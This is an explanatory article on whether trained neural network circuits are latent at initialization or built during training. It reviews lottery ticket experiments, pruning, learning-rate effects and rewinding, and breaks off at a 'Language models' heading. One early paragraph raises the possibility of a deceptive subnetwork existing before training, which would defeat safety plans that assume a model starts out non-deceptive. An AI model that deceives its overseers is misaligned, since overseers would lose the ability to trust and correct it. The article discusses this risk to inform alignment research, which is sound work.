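# Does training discover circuits latent at initialization or build them new?

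## What it would mean for a circuit to exist before training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful, such as naming the animal in a photograph or continuing a sentence. Researchers have found that trained networks contain circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. It is much less clear where these circuits come from. Training might select them from structure that the random weights happened to contain, or it might build them, and researchers have interpreted some of the same experiments as support for each view.

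### Weights, training and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A common type multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. *Initialization* means the random values that the weights have before training. They are random because if all the neurons in a layer started out identical, training would change them all in the same way and they would stay identical. Before training, only their random weights distinguish the neurons in a layer from each other.

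Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. For each weight, gradient descent computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces a weight *w* by *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small constant. This repeats with fresh examples, often many thousands of times. The rule does not refer to circuits, and it changes each weight only to reduce the loss, given the current values of all the other weights.

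Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. A *mask* is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that marks which weights to delete and which to keep, and a *subnetwork* is what remains of the network under a mask. A network with *n* weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so even a tiny network of 300 weights has more subnetworks than the observable universe has atoms. (This number causes a good deal of the trouble below.)

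Some of the later cases concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's embedding turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head scores how well numbers computed there match numbers computed at earlier positions, then copies over a blend of information, mostly from the positions that matched best.

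*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a piece of a network's graph, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. Features are properties of the input that neurons respond to. One example is a circuit that nobody designed in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored pathway for dog heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers and then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

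### Two pictures of training

One view, whose best-known wording comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020), is that in a freshly initialized network "there is a sub-network that is already decent at the task", and that training reinforces this subnetwork and dampens the rest so that they do not interfere. Kokotajlo was interpreting the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim in Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that a random network contains subnetworks which can train alone to about the full network's accuracy. More recently, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) suggests that, at least in settings where such subnetworks have been found, training is more like identifying an existing subnetwork than searching from scratch.

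On the other view, training builds computations that were not present in the random weights. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) more or less assumes this when it describes large models as starting out unorganised and gradually acquiring structure during training. A commenter on the essay *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* described the contrast as one between selection and construction. The commenter's model of pure selection is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that starts with every possible program and discards those that don't fit the data. Biological evolution is the contrasting case, since it took a very long time to build anything much like an agent.

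The difference matters for unwanted behaviour because changing how circuits form during training cannot prevent one that already exists at initialization. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a 2021 essay by Abram Demski, notes that some safety plans assume a network starts out non-deceptive and try to keep it that way during training. Those plans would fail if a deceptive subnetwork could exist before training, because their starting assumption would be wrong.

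### Four senses of "already there"

Kokotajlo later withdrew the gloss as a summary of what Frankle and Carbin had shown, after an exchange with Daniel Filan in the comments. Kokotajlo had argued that researchers find the starting subnetwork by taking the trained one and rewinding its weights to their initial values, so if the two were different things, training would have had to destroy the first and build another in exactly the same place. Filan replied that he expected exactly this, since the weights in a subnetwork change in response to all the weights around it. He then found the source of the misunderstanding. The rewound subnetworks are easy to train, but they do not perform well before training. Other work does find untrained subnetworks that perform well, but not by rewinding trained ones.

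"There is a good subnetwork at the start" has so far meant two different things, but it can mean at least four. Suppose a trained image network contains a neuron that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to everything else. The four meanings differ in what was true of that network before training.

The detector might have been *latent in the intact network*, meaning that the untrained network already computes the function somewhere and an observer can read it off without deleting or changing anything inside. Some neuron, or some simple weighted sum of neurons, would already give higher values for photographs of dogs than for other photographs. Training would then mainly need to strengthen the path from there to the output. This is plausible for an edge detector, which needs only a few weights to be roughly right by chance, but hard to believe for a dog detector, because the number of functions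 a network might compute grows far faster than the number of neurons it can contain.

The circuit might instead have been *latent under selection*, which means that the function appears only after someone has optimised a mask, or an encoding of the inputs and outputs, with the other weights left random. For example, a network might have no neuron that responds to dogs until someone deletes a particular half of its connections. An analogy with random letters shows how much this differs from the previous sense. A reader would need about 141 trillion random letters, on average, to find the word "retrievers" printed whole, but only about 260 if allowed to cross letters out. In a way the 260 letters contain the word, but most of the information lies in the choice of which ones to cross out.

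Something like this happens in real networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that brought untrained networks to 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on small colour photographs, where guessing gives 10%. They concluded that masking behaves like training. Such a subnetwork would not have to be visible beforehand. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains that the output of any one neuron mixes the outputs of all the subnetworks that include it, and there are usually exponentially many.

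With a *head start*, some random parts are placed so that training will develop them sooner than others, though the function itself is still absent. One neuron in the imagined network starts with weights tilted slightly towards fur. It is useless as a dog detector, but gradient descent improves it faster than its neighbours. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, describes this mechanism in networks with a single hidden layer. A neuron whose incoming weights start close to a useful direction grows exponentially faster. The first few such neurons to grow remove most of the error that would have driven the others to develop. The starting angles largely predict which neurons end up with large weights.

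In the last sense, *construction*, the function is absent at initialization, and the starting weights do little to determine whether or where it forms. For example, a neuron that detects dogs appears in run after run because detecting dogs reduces the loss on the training photographs, but nobody could have predicted from the random weights which neuron it would be.

Either side can claim a head start as evidence, because training selects the place where a function forms and also constructs the function. More than one sense of existing before training can also apply to the same network. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, a task simple enough that they could read off which pattern of signs each neuron held for each clause. One network reached an accuracy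 of 0.978. They made a mask that kept the largest quarter of its trained weights and applied it to the network's starting weights. Without further training, the masked network reached an accuracy of 0.856 and had many correct patterns that the unmasked starting network lacked. Deleting weights had created these patterns, so they were latent under selection, though much of the credit belongs to training, which produced the mask. The places where correct patterns formed in ordinary training also tended to start close to correct, which is a head start. When Bebchuk and Shavit trained only the surviving weights, accuracy rose to 0.963, often with the same pattern on a different neuron. They present these results as findings about toy networks.

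Some parts of a circuit can also exist before training even if the whole circuit does not. For example, a random network might well contain edge detectors, and training might then build a dog detector from them.

### Telling the senses apart

The obvious first test is to record every neuron's output in the intact random network, before any training, on photographs of dogs and of other things, and check whether any neuron distinguishes the two. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that two popular tools give plausible readings even on random networks: sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into candidate features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced an output. A plausible reading is therefore weak evidence without a comparison showing how often such readings arise by chance. And if reading the dog signal out of a random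 network takes a second, trained network, the dog detector is probably in the second network.

Testing for latency under selection means freezing the random weights and optimising only a mask or an encoding. Success shows that the function is available by selection, but not whether ordinary training would come close to it. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that well-performing subnetworks can exist at initialization without gradient descent finding them or focusing on them. Running the same search for an arbitrary target is a useful control. If the search produces a dog detector, but a mask can also turn the random network into a detector for nearly anything else, then the original weights contained nothing specific to dogs.

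To tell whether a circuit had a head start or was built during training, a researcher can change the starting weights and see whether the outcome changes. Some dependence is unavoidable, because neurons in the same layer initially differ only in their weights. A more useful test is whether the starting weights predict the outcome when other conditions vary. For example, a researcher can keep the starting weights, shuffle the order of the training photographs, and check whether the dog detector forms on the same neuron again.

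In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer with three layers and one attention head in each. Its task was to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that had followed it. That takes two heads in different layers, so three different pairs could do it. When the researchers changed two of the starting values, the pair that formed the circuit changed too, in places very abruptly. The data ensured that some circuit would form, and the starting weights determined which one. But a circuit's initial advantage can evidently be hard to see in any single weight. The pair in layers 2 and 3 won when its own parts started out large, while the pair in layers 1 and 3 gained from a large starting value in a part that it does not use. The pair in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large value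 both in one of its own parts and in a part of the layers 2 and 3 circuit, perhaps because strengthening that circuit holds back the layers 1 and 3 circuit.

Finally, researchers can track a circuit through training by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts the attention heads involved in this same kind of copying. Most of the circuit formed in about the first 5,000 steps, and the count then levelled off at 33 to 43 heads. The study also tested heads against random positions in the text to measure how high they could score by chance. The 99th percentile of these chance scores changed little over about 140,000 steps, so early and late checkpoints are comparable. A rise from the chance level is evidence against a latent circuit in the intact network, at least for whatever the score measures. It does not show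 whether the circuit had a head start or was built new, because in both cases the function is absent at first and present later.

A circuit is also hard to track because its neurons can change while its function stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, it finds the smallest group of neurons that scores at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency for agreement. That group tended to shrink during early training, even while performance held constant, and levelled off around halfway through. In two runs with sudden jumps in loss, it grew instead. Biderman and colleagues cite similar work in which the general mechanism stayed consistent across checkpoints while the neurons in it fluctuated considerably. Someone who looks for a dog detector in the random network by inspecting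 only the neurons that form it after training may therefore be looking at the wrong neurons.

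## Winning tickets in small image networks

Much of the case for selection goes back to a puzzle about pruning. Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. But when they gave the pruned network fresh random weights and retrained it, it usually learned more slowly than the full network and ended up less accurate. It was unclear why training needed the extra weights if the finished network did not.

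Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin at MIT pruned a trained network and reset each surviving weight to the random value it had before training. The smaller network then trained well on its own. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, posted in 2018 and published in 2019, introduced the idea that random networks contain subnetworks whose initial weights happen to train well.

### Why ten neurons help when two are enough

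The April 2018 version of Frankle and Carbin's paper starts with the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden neurons can compute it. One outputs max(0, *a* − *b*), the other outputs max(0, *b* − *a*), and the network adds them. Yet when Frankle and Carbin trained networks with two hidden neurons, only 17.6% of the runs reached zero loss. They then trained networks with ten hidden neurons, pruned them to two, and reset the remaining neurons to their starting weights. After retraining, these two-neuron networks reached zero loss in about 79% of runs.

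The difficulty is that the two neurons have to respond to different cases. A neuron that outputs zero on an example gets no gradient from it, so if both neurons start out responding only to the same case, neither learns from the other case. In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) proved a similar result for a slightly different network. Their inputs are +1 or −1, and half of the hidden neurons add to the output while the other half subtract from it. The smallest such network that can compute XOR has two neurons of each kind. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both need a positive output, but they point in opposite directions, so one adding neuron has to start on each side. Two random neurons do this half of the time. The subtracting neurons must also start on opposite sides for the other two inputs, so only a quarter of the networks start with all four neurons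 well placed. In the other three quarters, gradient descent produces a network that gets at least one input wrong.

With five neurons of each kind, the chance that all five in a group land on the same side is 1/16, so the chance that both groups cover both sides is (15/16)², or about 88%. Counting pairs also shows the advantage. Ten neurons contain 45 pairs, and if each pair is as likely to succeed as a fresh two-neuron network, about eight would succeed on average, of which pruning has to find only one.

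None of these neurons computes anything useful at the start. Their random directions only settle which input each will come to handle.

### The hypothesis and the pruning procedure

The general claim needs some notation. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be a network with input *x* and weights θ, and let θ₀ be its random starting weights. For a mask *m*, the expression *m* ⊙ θ₀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, which turns the deleted weights into zeros. Suppose the full network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) at step *j*, with test accuracy *a*. Suppose the subnetwork, trained from *m* ⊙ θ₀ with its deleted weights fixed at zero, reaches its lowest validation loss at step *j*′, with test accuracy *a*′. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask *m* exists for which

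*j*′ ≤ *j*, *a*′ ≥ *a* and ‖*m*‖₀ ≪ |θ|,

where ‖*m*‖₀ is the number of weights that the mask keeps and |θ| is the number in the full network. A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a *winning ticket*. Validation loss normally falls and then rises again as the network overfits, so its lowest point is a reasonable measure of how fast a network learns. Nothing in the definition requires the subnetwork to be any good before training.

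There are far too many masks to try them all. Frankle and Carbin found theirs by *iterative magnitude pruning*:

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀, keep a copy, and set every entry of the mask to 1.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. In each layer, delete some of the surviving weights, choosing those that ended training closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀.
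5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough.

In their main experiment on handwritten digits, each round deleted 20% of the surviving weights (10% in the output layer), leaving about 21% of the network after seven rounds and about 3.6% after fifteen. Deleting all of these weights in one round also produced winning tickets, but larger ones. When they carried on from the trained weights after each round and reset them only at the end, the small networks learned more slowly and were less accurate than with a reset after every round.

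This procedure trains the full network in its first round and bases the mask on the results of training, so it doesn't identify the winning ticket from the random weights alone. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning before any training. They noticed that, in most layers, weights that started small tended to stay small, so they deleted the smallest ones. The resulting networks did even worse than winning tickets given fresh random weights.

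### Results on digits and small photographs

The digit classifier had two hidden layers, with 300 and 100 neurons, and about 266,000 weights. Frankle and Carbin averaged their results over five random starts. With 21% of the weights left, the winning tickets reached their lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Test accuracy peaked with 13.5% of the weights left, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. With further pruning both measures got worse, and at 3.6% of the weights, or roughly 9,500, they matched the full network's.

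The effects were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks used here, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, have two, four and six convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small group of weights at every position in the image.

| Network | Fastest learning, relative to the full network | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times as fast, with 8.8% of weights left | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
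| Conv-4 | 3.5 times as fast, with 9.2% left | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times as fast, with 15.1% left | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |

All three stayed above the full network's average accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained. (In deeper image networks, the same procedure found no winning tickets at the usual learning rates.)

### The same mask with fresh random weights

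These results alone do not show that the starting weights matter. The mask came from training on the same images, so perhaps the arrangement of connections suits the task and any starting weights would work. Frankle and Carbin tested this by keeping each ticket's mask and drawing new random weights from the original distribution three times. On the digits, with 21% of the weights left, the networks with new weights took 2.51 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. They became less accurate than the full network when about 21% of the weights were left, whereas the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%.

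The mask, data and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the starting values. A winning ticket evidently needs particular values on particular connections, and the overall spread of the values does not explain the difference. Many of the surviving weights had started out unusually large, but when Frankle and Carbin drew fresh weights from the tickets' own starting values, the networks did little better than with ordinary fresh weights. In the April 2018 version, they also kept the values but shuffled the positions of the connections within each layer, and accuracy dropped even sooner.

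The starting weights do not have to be exact, though. In one experiment, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* adds random noise to the tickets' starting weights. Noise half as large as the weights' original spread barely changed the accuracy, and even with noise three times that spread, the tickets did better than networks with fresh weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the sign of each weight was most of what mattered. When they gave all the surviving weights in a layer the same size and kept only their original signs, the networks trained about as well as winning tickets. This fits the noise experiment, because even the largest noise leaves more than half of the signs unchanged.

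It is still unclear whether the starting values were good in themselves or only good for that mask. The mask came from a training run that began at those values, so it would be surprising if it suited another set equally well. The neurons in a hidden layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and a different random start may lead to similar neurons in different places, in which case the old mask would delete the wrong connections.

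Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this explanation on larger image networks. They trained two full networks from different random starts, matched neurons with similar activity, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. The rearranged mask consistently worked better than the original and recovered much of the lost accuracy. It did not work well from the untrained weights, but neither did the ordinary winning tickets in those networks, and both needed weights from a little way into training. The result therefore does not carry over directly to the small networks, but it suggests that some of the damage in Frankle and Carbin's control came from a mismatch between mask and weights rather than from unlucky fresh weights. Winning tickets also can't be very rare, because the small networks kept producing them from new random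 starts.

Good starting values made learning on the digits faster and somewhat better, but training could build a decent classifier without them. The networks with fresh weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images as long as at least 5% of the weights remained. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) later reported that, with 10.7% of the weights left, winning tickets reached 98.3% test accuracy and subnetworks with random masks reached 97.5%.

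On the photographs, networks with fresh weights again took longer to learn the more they were pruned. But at moderate levels of pruning, the accuracy of Conv-2 and Conv-4 held steady or improved with fresh weights, so in those networks the mask was useful without the original initial weights.

### What Frankle and Carbin tested and what they conjectured

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that winning tickets exist, and Frankle and Carbin supported it by producing these subnetworks. They also proposed the lottery ticket conjecture, that ordinary training "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets. Frankle and Carbin described the conjecture as untested.

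The two claims probably became confused because the April 2018 version used the name "lottery ticket hypothesis" for the broader idea that training succeeds when some part of the network happens to start out well, and described gradient descent as driving the network towards that part. The published version separated the claims, but the name was already in use for both. The gloss that Kokotajlo later withdrew went beyond both.

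The evidence for the hypothesis doesn't settle the conjecture. If a subnetwork can learn the digits alone, full training might work by developing that subnetwork. But it might also develop many overlapping subnetworks, or spread the computation across weights that pruning later deletes, in which case the surviving weights could relearn the task differently.

Frankle and Carbin found some indirect evidence that larger networks contain better tickets. When they pruned digit networks of different original sizes down to the same number of weights, the tickets from larger networks were more accurate. However, they point out that this could also be because a larger network still has more neurons after pruning, so its weights can form arrangements that a smaller network has no room for. The larger networks also had little advantage in learning speed, and regardless of original size, the tickets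 fell back to the full network's accuracy when pruned to between 9,000 and 15,000 weights.

Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks help separate the two explanations. A layer of 16 neurons with all of its 256 connections reached an accuracy of 0.707. A layer of 32 neurons with a random half of its connections, also 256, reached 0.736. When the 256 connections were instead chosen by a mask from a trained network and started from their original weights, the 32-neuron layer reached 0.767, close to the 0.771 it reached with all of its connections. So about half of the improvement from 0.707 to 0.767 came from spreading the weights over more neurons, without a winning ticket.

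### Training alone and training in the full network

A winning ticket may develop differently when trained alone than it does inside the full network, because each weight's gradient depends on all the other weights. A weight in the ticket starts at the same value as in the full network, but its first gradient is computed at *m* ⊙ θ₀, where perhaps four fifths of the weights are zero, rather than at θ₀, where all the weights contribute to the output. The ticket makes different errors from the full network, so the first update is different, and later updates start from different weights.

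To measure how far apart the two runs end up, Frankle and colleagues trained winning tickets with 10.7% of the digit network's weights in isolation, then compared the final weights with the values the same weights reached in the full network. The distance between the two sets of values averaged 48.1 for winning tickets and 75.7 for random subnetworks of the same size. The angles between them were 53° and 84° respectively, where 90° would mean no relation. Winning tickets therefore come closer than random subnetworks to repeating what happened in the full network, which modestly supports the conjecture, but they don't come very close. Two copies of a ticket trained in isolation on the same images in different orders ended only 20.7 apart, so removing the rest of the network changed the outcome much more than reordering the data did.

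Bebchuk and Shavit made the same comparison in terms of what the neurons computed. When trained alone, their tickets had only about 53% of the full network's correct patterns on the same neurons, although the accuracy was nearly identical. Random masks recovered about 20%. So in these networks, a ticket can match the full network's accuracy while doing much of its computation in different neurons.

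### A head start

These experiments support a head start better than the other three senses of "already there". A ticket still needs training to classify accurately. When Zhou and colleagues applied masks of Frankle and Carbin's kind to untrained digit networks, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. That is well above chance, so part of the function was latent under selection, but it is far below the roughly 98% that the tickets reach after training.

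Frankle and Carbin also found that, during training of the full network, the weights that ended up in the winning ticket moved further than the others. Pruning by final size favours weights that grew, which may account for some of this, but one would expect the opposite if the ticket's weights had started close to their final values.

The toy networks show most directly what this advantage can consist of. Bebchuk and Shavit examined the places where each network's correct patterns would eventually form. Before training, 69.3% of these places in winning tickets held a pattern at most one sign away from correct, compared with 54.6% under random masks. Across all places in the network, such near-correct patterns were equally common under both kinds of mask, at about 37%. The tickets started with about as many near-correct patterns as the random subnetworks, but more of them were in places where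 training could use them.

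## Failed replications in larger networks, and rewinding to an early checkpoint

Researchers soon looked for winning tickets in networks closer to those used in practice, but did not find them under standard training settings. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts over a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and a Transformer that translates English into German. They gradually deleted small weights during training until 50% to 98% of the weights were gone. They then retrained the masked networks, some from their original starting weights and some from new ones. For the Transformer, they used five masks at each level of pruning and five runs per mask.

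None of the retrained networks matched the ones that had kept their trained weights. Doubling the training time helped the networks with fresh weights but did not close the gap, which grew as the masks removed more weights. With longer training and lighter pruning in the first and last layers, a ResNet-50 pruned during training reached 76.52% accuracy with about a fifth of its weights, compared with 76.69% for the full network. A sparse network therefore had enough capacity for a good solution, but training could not reach one when the mask was in place from the start.

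Gale and colleagues suspected that the replication failed because the tasks were harder and the networks larger. Their test also differed from Frankle and Carbin's because they took each mask from one gradual pruning run instead of repeated rounds of pruning and resetting.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether a pruned network needs its trained weights. When they removed whole channels (sets of neurons that apply the same weights across the image), networks retrained from new random weights usually did at least as well as those that kept their trained weights. Results were mixed when they deleted individual weights, as Frankle and Carbin did. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a VGG-19 network with 95% of its convolutional weights deleted reached 93.6% accuracy from new random weights, about the same as the full network. On ImageNet,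 a ResNet-50 with 60% deleted reached only 74.9% from new random weights, even with twice the training, while one that kept its trained weights reached 76.1%.

### Learning rate and warmup

Liu and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Frankle and Carbin to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. They deleted 80% of the weights of two networks in a single round, then trained each subnetwork from its original starting weights and from new random ones. The table shows average CIFAR-10 accuracy over five runs, in percent.

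| Network | Initial learning rate | Full network | Original starting weights | Fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |

The original initial weights helped only at the lower learning rate, 0.01, and the usual choice for these images is 0.1. The ResNet-50 subnetwork trained at 0.01 looks like a winning ticket because it nearly matches its full network, but it is less accurate than the subnetwork trained from fresh weights at 0.1. It comes close partly because the full network is easier to match at 0.01.

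*Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a reason for the pattern. It compared the largest weights before and after training. If the two sets were unrelated, the top 10% before and the top 10% after would overlap by about a tenth. In ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, the overlap was notably greater at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1. At a low learning rate, weights that start large tend to stay large, so a mask that keeps the largest final weights also keeps many that were large at the start. The paper concluded that winning tickets are a sign of insufficient training.

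Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, found that the length of training matters too. At a learning rate of 0.005, they trained ResNet-20 for 78 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, about as long as Frankle and Carbin had. The full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the same mask with new random weights 80.3%. After 160 passes, the full network reached 89.6% and the ticket 87.4%, which was too far below the full network to count as a winning ticket.

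They proposed a stricter definition. A "jackpot" ticket must come close to the full network's accuracy at its best learning rate and with enough training (within half a percentage point on CIFAR-10). It must also clearly beat both the same mask with fresh weights and a small dense network with the same number of weights. A "secondary prize" ticket only needs to match the full network when both train at the same, possibly poor, learning rate. Across several networks and four image datasets, they found no clear jackpot tickets, though MobileNet-v1 on CIFAR-10 was borderline. Most of the networks had secondary prize tickets on small datasets, but ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had none on ImageNet or a reduced version of it.

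One of their checks, which let the ticket train at a different learning rate from the full network, fits the explanation about large weights. Training the full ResNet-20 at 0.01 instead of 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 92.4% to 90.3%, but raised the accuracy of the best ticket found by repeated pruning from 87.3% to 89.7%.

However, insufficient training can't be the whole explanation. Frankle and Carbin had also found tickets in deeper networks by using warmup, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), a VGG-16 trained with warmup to the usual peak learning rate reached 93.4%, close to the 93.7% it reached without warmup. Its winning ticket, with 1.5% of the weights, reached 93.2%, while the same mask with fresh weights reached 90.7%. The ticket was clearly better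 than fresh weights even though the full network had trained well. It was half a point below the best full network, right at the margin that Ma and colleagues allow.

The number of weights doesn't explain the failures either. ResNet-20 has about 274,000 weights, hardly more than the digit classifier, but it has no winning tickets at the standard settings. Conv-4 has 2.4 million and does have winning tickets.

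### Measuring whether data order changes the result

Lower learning rates and warmup both reduce the effect of noise early in training. The noise comes from the way networks train. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient only approximates the gradient over all the data, and a different order of examples gives different steps. Frankle and colleagues measured how much this matters with a procedure they call instability analysis:

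1. Train a network from its random starting weights to step *k*. (For *k* = 0, use the starting weights themselves.)
2. Make two copies.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. Call the final weights *W*₁ and *W*₂.
4. Blend the two results by computing α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂ for 30 values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of each blend.
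5. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error along this line.

In symbols, if *E*(*W*) is the error of a network with weights *W*, the instability is

max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)].

Frankle and colleagues call a network stable at step *k* if this rise in error is below two percentage points. The two solutions then have *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that error stays roughly constant along the straight line between them. Blending is a demanding test because two accurate networks can produce a useless blend, for example if similar detectors are on different neurons in each.

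This resembles the shuffling test suggested earlier for the dog detector, but it compares whole networks, so it can't show which circuits moved.

The full digit classifier was stable from initialization, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line between copies. For the other full networks, copies made at initialization ended up so far apart that their blends did no better than guessing. All of these networks became stable later in training, as measured on the test images. Because copies made later also have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every pair of copies for a full-length run, and got practically the same results.

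### Rewinding the surviving weights

They then applied the analysis to pruned networks, rewinding the surviving weights to their values at step *k* rather than to initialization, and training from there. The table gives the results for standard training settings. The shortfall is how far the pruned network's accuracy fell below the full network's when they reset the surviving weights to initialization. The last two columns show how far into training each network became stable.

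| Network and images | Shortfall | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.1 points | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% | 3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% | 20% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% | 16% |

At these levels of pruning, the subnetworks matched the full networks' accuracy only when they were stable. The digit tickets were stable and accurate from initialization, and so were the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 tickets when the full networks trained with warmup or a low learning rate. At the standard settings, the larger networks' subnetworks were about as accurate from initialization as with fresh weights (73.7% against 73.4% for ResNet-50). But rewinding them to roughly the point where they became stable brought them up to the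 full networks' accuracy.

Stability and full accuracy do not coincide at every subnetwork size. In ResNet-20, they arrived together when about 13% to 51% of the weights remained. With more than 80% left, even random subnetworks could reach full accuracy, and with less than 13% left, none of the rewinding points Frankle and colleagues tried was enough to reach it.

They did not call the rewound subnetworks winning tickets, because the weights are no longer random. The revised hypothesis is that, for some step *k* early in training and some mask *m*, the subnetwork *m* ⊙ *W*ₖ can finish training alone and match the full network. Frankle's 2023 thesis claims that typical image networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training". This is a weaker claim about randomness than the original, since a network that has completed 5.5% of its training on ImageNet has already seen the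 whole training set five times.

### Built early or hidden by noise

There are two ways to interpret rewinding. Training may build the ticket in its first steps, in which case it was not there at initialization. Or the starting weights may already be good enough, but noise early in training keeps the subnetwork from using them.

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) supports the first interpretation. It found that the weights are already far from random after the early phase, and that shuffling them greatly harms performance even when every sign stays the same. The changes also depend on the data. Training on the images without their labels could roughly reproduce them, but took about 32 times as long. The shuffling result is weaker evidence than the dependence on data, because a ticket can depend on which connection has which value even when all the values are random, as in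 Frankle and Carbin's small networks.

If training does build something, it sometimes does so very quickly. In 2019, Frankle and colleagues rewound VGG-19 to step 100 of 112,000, after it had processed about a seventh of the training images. The resulting subnetwork was more accurate than the full network, while one reset to initialization was no better than one given fresh weights.

The most direct evidence for the second interpretation comes from making training less noisy without changing the starting weights. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, did this with larger batches, whose gradients vary less from one batch to the next. With the usual 128 images per batch, ResNet-20's original starting weights were no better than fresh ones. With 1,024 or 2,048, the same procedure found winning tickets at initialization, without rewinding. Maene and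 colleagues also made tickets disappear from Conv-4 by using small batches and pulling weights more strongly towards zero.

So a mask can work on ResNet-20 without training first improving the starting weights. It is less clear that noise had hidden a ticket that was good in its own right. Maene and colleagues also added a penalty that pushed each round of training away from the solutions of earlier rounds. The large-batch tickets then did about as well as fresh weights, although the penalty did not noticeably affect networks with fresh weights. When they instead pulled noisy, small-batch training towards the earlier solutions, they found tickets, but these did worse than rewound ones.

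A ticket seems to need a starting point from which training leads back to a solution like the one that produced its mask. With small batches, successive rounds of pruning and retraining ended in almost perpendicular directions, as one would expect of unrelated networks, whereas with large batches the angles were very small. Noise therefore matters because it changes which solution the starting weights lead to, and by the rewinding point the early steps have already determined much of that outcome.

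In ordinary training of these deeper networks, then, the random weights give less of a head start than they do in the digit classifier. The solution also depends on the order of the data. Particular circuits could still have a head start, since two solutions can share many circuits even when a blend of their weights performs poorly.

It is still unknown whether large batches would reveal tickets at initialization on ImageNet. Maene and colleagues estimated that even a minimal version of the experiment would take over 350 days on their hardware. They tried a lower learning rate on ResNet-50 instead. This narrowed the shortfall only slightly, from 2.4 points to 2.0, and it also reduced the full network's accuracy from 76.1% to 72.1%, which made that network easier to match.

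### Language models

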